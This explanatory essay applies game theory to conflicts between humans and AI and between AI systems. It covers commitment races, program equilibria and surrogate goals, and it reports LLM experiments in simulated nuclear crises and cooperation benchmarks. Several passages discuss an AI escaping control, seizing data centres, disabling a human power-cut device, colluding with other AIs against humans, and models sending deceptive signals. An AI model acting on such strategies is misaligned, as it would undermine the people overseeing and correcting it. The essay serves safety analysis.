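One of the ways Brams offers the omniscient player out of the paradox is to let both players change their moves after their first choices. Suppose the AI has swerved and the human has driven on. If the AI steers back into the road, the human does better to swerve than to crash, and the AI can then stop changing moves with a payoff of 4. A human who expects this has a reason to compromise from the start. The compromise is also stable, because a driver who broke it would set off the same series of moves and end up with a payoff of 2.

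In a repeated game, the AI could also overcome its handicap by threatening to crash whenever the human drove on. Carrying out the threat would lower the AI's payoff in that round from 2 to 1 and the human's from 4 to 1. If one crash persuaded the human to swerve from then on, and the AI swerved too, the AI would make up its loss in the next round. Brams connects this power with immortality, since a player with an endless future has the most time to recover what it loses by carrying out threats.

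Jordan (2023) argues in *Game theory and omniscience* that these remedies fail for normal games, in which each player makes a single choice. Brams's remedies do change the game, and they work only if both drivers survive a crash or have time to turn away from one. The handicap is therefore hardest to escape in a conflict that would be over after one clash, such as an all-out war for control.

### The strength of being bound

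In chicken, the AI's freedom to swerve puts it at a disadvantage, as does its foresight. If it threw its steering wheel out of the window while the human watched, it could no longer swerve. The human would then have to swerve, and the AI would get a payoff of 4.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why giving up a choice can be an advantage. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000. The buyer can say that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would now cost the buyer $21,001 in total, more than the house is worth. The buyer's claim is now true, and the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

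Schelling then imagines a culture in which anyone who says "cross my heart" is absolutely bound. The first person to make an offer in these words ends the bargaining, because the other person can only accept it or get nothing. Committing first would give the same advantage in a bargain between humans and an AI. If they have even odds in a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources, each would accept any share above 0.4 of the original total. The side that first binds itself to take no less than 0.59 leaves the other 0.41, and so gets nearly everything that peace saves.

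Moving first helps in chicken and in bargaining because the other side's best reply to a firm stand is to give way. It is a disadvantage in matching pennies, where a player who visibly chooses heads will lose.

Schelling concluded that intelligence and strength "are by no means universal advantages" in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as a truly stubborn one, which is also part of the thinking behind the madman theory. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, Schelling remarks that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had stayed up all night checking the calculations. By contrast, if people think an AI is always recalculating, they will expect it to abandon any threat that no longer serves its interests.

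### Who can bind themselves better?

A commitment works only if the other side knows about it and believes it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, Soviet leaders build a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks their country, but it fails to deter an attack because they have not yet announced it. The following table applies this test to the main ways an AI or humans might bind themselves.

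| Commitment | Why it would bind | What the other side must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| An AI retrains itself never to give way | It no longer wants to concede | Its new goals, and that it cannot change them back |
| An AI shows its code | The code determines what it does | That this is the code actually running |
| An AI hands the decision to a simple program | The program cannot reconsider | The program, and that the AI cannot override it |
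| Humans pass a law | Officials have no authority to concede | The text, and how quickly lawmakers could change it |
| Humans install an automatic response | Nobody has to decide to carry it out | That the mechanism works and is hard to disable |
| Humans divide authority | No single negotiator can concede | Who has to agree, and how hard they are to persuade |

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. For example, they could change their own goals through further training and prove it with tools that examine a system's internal workings. This would take much better tools than exist today, because a trained model consists of billions of numbers, and showing them to someone does not reveal what the model will do in a crisis. A short program that refuses every offer below one half is much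 easier to check, but it will refuse even when that leads to disaster.

An AI that can rewrite itself to make a commitment may also be able to undo the change. People who control the computers it runs on could lock the new version in place and test copies of it. They could not do this with an AI that had escaped, and they could not know whether an unaltered copy was running somewhere else. An AI might therefore be able to make more believable commitments while under human control than after it has become more powerful.

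Human commitments are often easier to see. Schelling gives the example of American diplomats whose position is fixed by law, when Congress will not meet in time to change it. Foreign governments can read the law and look up the date of the next session. A government can also stir up public opinion until it cannot concede without disgrace.

But such arrangements have a loophole. The seller of the house could offer the person holding the bet a small payment to cancel it, and if that person refused, threaten to sell for $16,000, which would make the bet worthless. A persuasive AI might do the same with legislators, or with the engineers who maintained an automatic cut-off. Schelling's remedy is to bet with many people, so that negotiating with all of them is too expensive. This is a reason to divide authority widely, although an AI that could hold thousands of conversations at once would be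 harder to stop this way than a human seller.

These devices work better for threats than for promises. A negotiator who needs a vote to make concessions also needs one to promise an AI lasting rights. A device that binds an AI today can keep it from breaking its promises as it grows more powerful only if the AI remains unable to break the device.

### Racing to commit

If the first to commit wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. Schelling showed the danger in a version of his story where people bargain by post. Each person is bound by a commitment as soon as they sign it, but the other learns of it only when the letter arrives. Their letters may cross in the post, leaving both bound to incompatible demands.

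The table below works out how often this would happen between humans and an AI with even odds in a war. Each side must decide whether to bind itself to a demand or wait, without knowing what the other has done. If both wait, they split the resources evenly. If only one commits, the other accepts what is left. There are two equilibria in which one side commits and the other waits, and a third in which both choose at random, with these results:

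| Share each side would demand | What each gets if commitments clash | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.4 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.59 | 0.4 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.59 | 0.1 | 22.5% | 5% |

Greedier demands clash more often, because a side that waits and then gives way gets little more than it would from war. When a clash would be more destructive, both sides are more careful, but the clashes that still happen do more damage.

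*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that advanced AIs could fall into a race of this kind. It describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about, as "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. They are also "cowards" because they will give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for them.

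The outcome of this race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in which they act. Suppose an AI works out, after long thought, that a rival will never accept less than 60 per cent. If the AI is still free to choose, its best reply is to take 40. If it had committed before working this out, the rival might have adjusted instead. Agents therefore have a reason to commit early, even though they know less then and are more likely to commit to something foolish.

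In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying severely, but they define it differently. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

Two AIs that both mean to be fair can go to war even when the two definitions give nearly the same division. Suppose AI A's payoff is proportional to its share of the resources, AI B's is proportional to the square root of its share, and both get nothing without a deal. Nash's solution gives B a third of the resources, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 38 per cent. If A insists on the first and B on the second, their demands add up to about 105 per cent of the resources, so no deal can satisfy both.

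People also make rash threats, but they usually can't bind themselves to carry them out. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI might be able to make itself follow through by changing its code. It might also care less about its reputation, especially if it didn't expect to deal with many other powerful agents.

The obvious objection is that a very intelligent AI would see the danger and avoid it. Kokotajlo replies that an AI is under pressure to commit before it becomes that wise, and that an early commitment stays in force later. This shows how a capable agent could end up in such a war, but not that it is likely to. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big, and an AI that gave some weight to fairness or followed ordinary social norms would not fit the description of a bully and a coward.

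### Ways to avoid the race

An agent can make a commitment that depends on what the other side does. In chicken, the AI that foresees the human's choice could bind itself to copy it. The human would then swerve, because swerving would give 3 and driving on would give 1. Both would get 3, which is more than the AI got with foresight alone. The AI has to be bound because otherwise it would drive on whenever it foresaw the human swerving.

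DiGiovanni describes more flexible commitments, which an agent makes in stages. It might rule out certain demands early and decide on the rest when it knows more, or pass the decision to a successor trained to bargain in a particular way. Agents that can read each other's code could also make commitments that depend on the opponent's whole decision procedure. Conditional commitments do not remove the race completely, since two agents might still hurry to make incompatible ones.

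Another reply is a policy of refusing threats. A bully that can see in advance that its target will never give in has no reason to make the threat. But the policy is dangerous against an opponent that has already committed itself, or that cannot tell that the policy exists. It also requires a definition of a threat, which is where the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example went wrong.

Refusing only some of the time reduces the harm from such mistakes. Suppose two sides are dividing 10 units, and one of them thinks an even split is fair. If the other demands 6, the first side can accept with 80 per cent probability. The other side then gets 4.8 on average, less than the 5 it would have got from an even split. If the demand is 5.25, the first side needs to refuse only about one time in twenty, so two sides with slightly different ideas of fairness would nearly always reach a deal. An opponent could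 still try to defeat this policy by committing to punish every refusal.

An agent may also choose not to learn what the other side has done. Schelling pointed out that someone who cannot receive messages may have an advantage, because no message can talk them out of their commitment. If one driver wears a blindfold, the other gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel. In the original example, the AI would get 2.5 on average instead of 2 if it gave up its foresight and the human believed it had. A weaker player is more easily believed, because its opponent has less reason to suspect it of hidden foresight.

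DiGiovanni suggests that an agent could stop taking in information until it can commit to a better policy, but warns that the other agent might do the same. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post about artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and then defended only the weaker claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap in demands from becoming a disaster.

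### When capability brings commitment power

Commitment can change how two sides divide the resources they save by avoiding a war, but it can't gain either side more than those resources on top of what it would expect from fighting. An AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources will insist on at least 0.72 of the total, so humans who committed first could get nearly 0.28. That is still the smaller share, but it is more than three times the roughly 0.08 they would get if the AI committed first. If the AI learned to win without destroying anything, even perfect commitment would get humans only 0.1.

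Within those limits, the more capable side gains if its abilities let it bind itself first, in a way its opponent can check. An AI could be well placed to do this, because it might alter itself in minutes, while a legislature takes months to pass a law. But humans can pass laws before they train the AI, and a system that learned about those laws during training would know of the human commitments before it could make any of its own. By committing this early, humans would give up flexibility while they still understood little about the systems, so it would be safer to fix a few simple limits than a detailed set of demands.

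Humans can exploit an AI that predicts them well, stays free to adjust, and would rather give way than fight. Suppose they install a device that will cut power to the AI's data centres if the AI seizes control of them, and they cannot switch the device off quickly. An AI that foresees the power cut will not seize the data centres, whereas a less perceptive one might try. The AI's foresight therefore helps the humans as long as it cannot disable the device. Once it can, its foresight will help it choose when to act.

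## Conflict between AI systems

Advanced AI systems could also come into conflict with each other. Two companies' AIs might compete for the same customers, two countries' AIs might command rival armies, and two AIs that had escaped human control might try to take over the same data centres. War is wasteful, so very capable agents would have good reason to look for a deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) accepts that AIs might be good at making deals, since they could consider more possible settlements than people can, monitor agreements, and judge their own uncertainty better.

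Hammond and colleagues doubt that greater capability alone would prevent conflict between AI systems. They point out that adults can stop children from fighting but still fight each other. Many negotiations fail because each side gains by hiding what it knows, and a more capable negotiator has the same incentive. Making every AI loyal to its owner would not be enough either, because AIs serving owners with opposed interests would come into conflict too.

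### Programs that read each other's code

AIs have an advantage over human negotiators because one program can read another's code before deciding what to do. In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of a move, and each program reads the other's code before choosing a move. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed such games in 2004, and a few researchers had used the idea earlier.

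Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. A lone defector gets 4 and its victim gets 0. The simplest program that brings cooperation checks whether the opponent's program is an exact copy of itself. It cooperates if so and defects if not. Suppose both players submit this program:

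1. Each program finds that the two texts are identical and cooperates, so both players get 3.
2. If one player switches to any other program, the copy-only program notices the difference and defects.
3. The player who switched can then get at most 1, by defecting as well.

Neither player gains by switching programs, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, unlike in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

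However, the two programs must match exactly. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on how the program runs. Two developers who both wanted peace but wrote their programs separately would each get a payoff of 1.

A sturdier program runs its opponent's code to see what the opponent will do. If both programs always did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the move it sees. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average, when a simulated program cooperates outright. Each program back up the chain then copies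 that move, so both real programs cooperate.

A player who instead submitted a program that always defected would get a payoff of 4 in 5 per cent of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.15, compared with 3 for cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation stays an equilibrium as long as the chance of cooperating outright is at most two thirds.

This method works even on programs that are hard to understand, because it only has to run them. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), the programs could be prompts that people write for language models. With a third player, however, each program may have to simulate two others. With the same 5 per cent chance, each simulation then starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations can grow without end.

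Other programs rely on proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) proposed one that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other instead of getting stuck, each waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if one can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, then the statement does have a proof.

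If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The programs' code is enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem, a proof that both programs cooperate therefore does exist, so both find it and cooperate. A real program cannot search forever, but the mathematician Andrew Critch showed that the method still works if each program checks only proofs up to some fixed length.

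Oesterheld proves that the simulating and proof-based programs also cooperate with each other, so two developers would not need to choose the same method. One proof-based version is designed to defect against any program that cooperates with everyone, so an AI that always cooperated would get nothing against it.

It is much less clear whether real AIs could use such programs. Such proofs are possible for short programs but not yet for large language models, and Hammond and colleagues note that this kind of transparency has had no practical uses so far. Even in theory, transparency does not guarantee peace, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

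*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for agents to commit to a joint plan without revealing their code. Each agent announces a move, then decides whether to be bound by the joint plan, which takes effect only if all agree. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. But the method needs a way to enforce the plan, which may not exist in a war.

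### Why AIs might make incompatible demands

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious improvement on mutual defection. When two AIs divide a resource, however, many different deals are better for both than war, and reading each other's code does not tell them which to choose. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that such transparency could even make matters worse by making aggressive commitments more believable, and so more attractive.

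DiGiovanni's model, which the same research group published in June 2026, describes how this could lead to conflict. Each AI first commits to a program that will bargain for it. The program takes information about the other AI's program and returns a demand and a fallback plan in case bargaining fails. Once each AI knows the other's program, the programs bargain. They divide the resource if their demands are compatible, and otherwise each follows its fallback plan, which may mean war. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would give in. Otherwise it insists on at least half, and fights if Bob refuses.

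Most of the bargaining theory described so far predicts a Nash equilibrium, but DiGiovanni's model does not. The AIs have to make some of their commitments before they know each other's, and the model does not assume they guess correctly. Suppose Alice commits to demanding 50 per cent and Bob to demanding 70, and a war would leave each with 25. Alice would have done better to settle for 30, and Bob for 50, so their choices are not an equilibrium. Both demands may still have been reasonable guesses about what the other would accept. More intelligence would not necessarily help, because many pairs of demands would be equilibria and each AI would have to guess which pair the other expected.

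The model assumes that neither AI can hide its strength and that every commitment is fully believable. It leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers. These are large simplifications, but they make the result more striking, because the AIs can end up at war without either one bluffing or breaking a promise.

Humans may add to the danger by handing decisions to automated systems. Hammond and colleagues explain that an automated threat may be believable only if people cannot call it off, which gives governments a reason to remove people from the decision. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it to be correct.

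### Making a clash harmless

If AIs cannot be sure of avoiding incompatible demands, they might still agree to make the consequences less severe. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies people who let representatives, such as AIs, bargain for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves each person at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the representatives would have bargained. The people therefore do not have to predict the bargaining or agree on what is fair.

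A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an AI to draw threats away from what its owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob instructs the AI negotiating for him to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the AI will be just as likely to give in.

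If the AI refuses 30 per cent of such threats and Alice then runs advertisements that cost Bob $500 in sales, the advertisements cost him an average of $150 per threat. That loss falls to zero if Alice threatens to burn money instead. She loses nothing by switching but gains nothing either, so Bob could give her a reason to switch by making the AI slightly less willing to give in to threats about advertisements. Alice would also have to believe that the AI really had its new goal.

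In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to seize it. If both send armies, they fight and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. The countries could instead tell their commissions to raise no army and claim the desert only by sending a leader there. If both leaders turn up, nobody fights and each country actually gets 1, but the commissions must treat the outcome as if each country got −3.

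The new game has the same payoffs for the commissions as the old one, so they should play it the same way. In the equilibrium where both choose at random with the same odds, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in sixteen. Making the clash harmless raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The gain is larger if the commissions clash more often and smaller if they clash less often, but neither country can end up worse off. Each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives the same ones, because a country with an army could invade one without an army.

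AIs might agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, as the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests in a research agenda that compares this to settling a battle by single combat. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the AIs' programs instead renegotiate after making incompatible demands. Under one version of this scheme, neither AI does worse than if it had accepted the other's demand in full. For example, if each demanded 60 per cent and war would have left each with 25 per cent, both would get at least 40 per cent.

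An AI may demand more once a clash would do it less damage. In the earlier example of a race to commit, both sides made greedy demands much more often when this was the case. The AIs must therefore keep bargaining as if a clash would still be a disaster, and each needs a way to check that the other is doing so. They may also disagree about which harmless outcome to use.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs would probably adopt such schemes without help, but fears that the AIs or their developers might rule the schemes out by mistake. For example, a strict rule that an AI must never change its own goals without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if it could not reach anyone to approve the change.

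Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested ways to get current language models to adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Training the model on suitable examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate steps, in which the model recognized a threat to burn money, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

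The separation matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in to it. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The training experiments all used GPT-3.5, an old model, and nobody tried to exploit the agents, so the results show only that the idea can be implemented.

### Whether AIs would side with each other

The same tools that help AIs avoid fighting could help them unite against people. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AIs collusion. They cite evidence that pricing algorithms have colluded in the German petrol market and warn that many plans for keeping AI safe rely on one AI to check another. AIs built from the same underlying model may be able to predict each other especially easily.

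Two AIs that are each misaligned with humans may not be aligned with each other, although copies with identical goals would have nothing to bargain over. Suppose a weaker AI can join a stronger one against humans or join humans against the stronger one. The two AIs together would have a 70 per cent chance of winning, while the weaker AI and humans would have a 50 per cent chance. Both potential partners promise the weaker AI the same share of the gains, and it gets nothing if its side loses or its partner breaks the promise.

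If the weaker AI thinks humans are 90 per cent likely to keep their word, it should side with them unless it thinks the stronger AI is at least 64 per cent likely to keep its own. A powerful AI might have little reason to honour the deal after winning, so humans could be the better partner. But if the AIs could read each other's code and be certain the promise would be kept, humans would have to offer more than one and a half times as large a share to win the weaker AI over. Humans therefore have an interest in keeping their promises believable and in AIs being unable to make secret commitments to each other.

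AIs sometimes fail to cooperate even when all of them would benefit. Hammond and colleagues describe a test called GovSim, in which groups of language models shared a lake of fish, a pasture or the right to pollute. The best of 15 models kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about what more capable AIs could do if they wanted to conspire.

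### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave in conflicts with each other. The most detailed of these experiments is reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). In each game, two models led fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

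On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. The models chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that model knew it was accidental.

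Nine games had no stated deadline, and 12 had one. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against copies of themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Signals that matched actions | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Turns that treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |

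GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, even when it was losing. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of those games but in all of its games with a deadline. As a deadline approached, a losing side had little to gain from further restraint, much as an AI that expects to be shut down soon has little to lose by fighting. All six of GPT-5.2's wins came in the eight games with a deadline. The chance of this would have been only about 3 per cent if the wins had fallen at random among its 12 games. However, only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other differences between the scenarios.

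GPT-5.2's opponents failed to predict the change in its behaviour. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces. In a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 when it mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, and GPT-5.2 won by threatening an all-out nuclear attack. Claude's predictions had been the most accurate in games without a deadline, but they relied on patterns in GPT-5.2's behaviour that no longer held near a deadline.

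Claude's signals were reliable mainly when little was at stake. For minor actions, its signal and action matched 84 per cent of the time. For mid-level actions, where nuclear weapons came into play, it did something more violent than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the most violent actions. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it.

Opponents backed down to a less violent action after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats, shows of force or attacks. When models used nuclear weapons, the figure fell to 18 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even the minor ones. Two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as highly credible, yet they were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh.

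Gemini, which most often treated unpredictability as a strategy, won the fewest games and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. This fits the poor record of the madman strategy among human leaders, but it is weak evidence against the strategy. The prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so a model's references to its own unpredictability may have come from the prompt.

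The scripts probably encouraged aggression in other ways too. In some games, the prompt told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. A nuclear war also did the models no harm, and every game had a winner. A model that acts out a ruthless leader in a story may behave differently when it controls something real. But the results show that a model's restraint in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

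The results also do not rank the models by capability. Claude Sonnet 4, the oldest of the three, had the best overall record, and GPT-5.2 went from last place to first when the games had deadlines. Developers have since released more capable models, which might play differently.

### Attack or wait

Simpler games make it easier to see what causes a fight. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) play a game in which each agent could attack or do nothing in each period. The payoffs were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the first attack ended the game. Each model played 20 games in each of four versions, 320 in total. All games stopped after ten periods if nobody attacked, but the agents knew this in only one version.

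| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known to last ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents, unknown length, with public messages | 42.5% |

Game theory predicts that when both sides know how long a game will last, they will attack in the first period. In the last period of a ten-period game, neither side has future cooperation to protect, so both attack. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The models' behavior did not fully match this prediction, since they waited an average of 1.7 periods before a war. In the basic version, almost every war began in the first period.

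Part of the increase with three agents may come from having one more agent that could attack. If each agent in the basic version had the same independent chance of attacking at some point, adding a third would raise the overall chance of war from 65 to about 79 per cent, close to what Chupilkin observed. This comparison is rough because the agents' choices were not really independent, as both attacked at once in about half of the basic version's wars. Chupilkin also found that the models' private reasoning focused more on vulnerability and striking first when there were three agents.

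Messages reduced conflict even though nothing forced the agents to keep their word. This is surprising in a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes more sense if the agents expected the game to continue and treated it more like a stag hunt, where a promise can reassure an agent that wants peace but fears an attack.

Chupilkin warns that models are not stand-ins for human leaders and that other prompts might produce different numbers. The models differed greatly in how aggressive they were initially, but all responded to the rule changes in broadly the same way. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effects of a known ending and of communication than for any particular rate of war.

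### Does a more capable model cooperate more?

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether capability brings cooperation. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 stories, each with the payoffs of a simple game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. The researchers then asked 15 models what to do and counted how often the models chose the action that was best for both sides together.

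The models failed to do so 39 per cent of the time. The next table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for five models. The last column also covers three other games.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% | 88% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 79% | 71% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% | 63% |
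| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 79% | 46% |

Capability did not predict these results. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, cooperated more often than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 also cooperated less than GPT-4o, a much older model from the same company. But Claude 4.5 Opus, which is also highly capable, cooperated the most. Differences in training are a plausible explanation.

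Defecting is the dominant strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, so a low score there is not a mistake in reasoning. The stag hunt results are more worrying, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro usually chose the safe option there too. Both players in a stag hunt do best if they cooperate, so mistrust alone was enough to stop the models from cooperating.

Cobben and colleagues tried five kinds of changes to the rules, which improved the outcomes by up to 31 per cent. Adding a mediator worked best. Like the nuclear crises, though, the test measures what models choose in a story. The researchers found almost no sign in the written reasoning that the models had detected the test, but that reasoning may leave out some of what affected their choices.

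The large differences between models could matter more than the average cooperation rate. Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated in only 2 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. If it met Claude 4.5 Opus in those scenarios and both chose as they did in the test, Grok would exploit Opus about 96 per cent of the time. To protect itself without giving up on cooperation, Opus would need a way to find out beforehand what its opponent would do.
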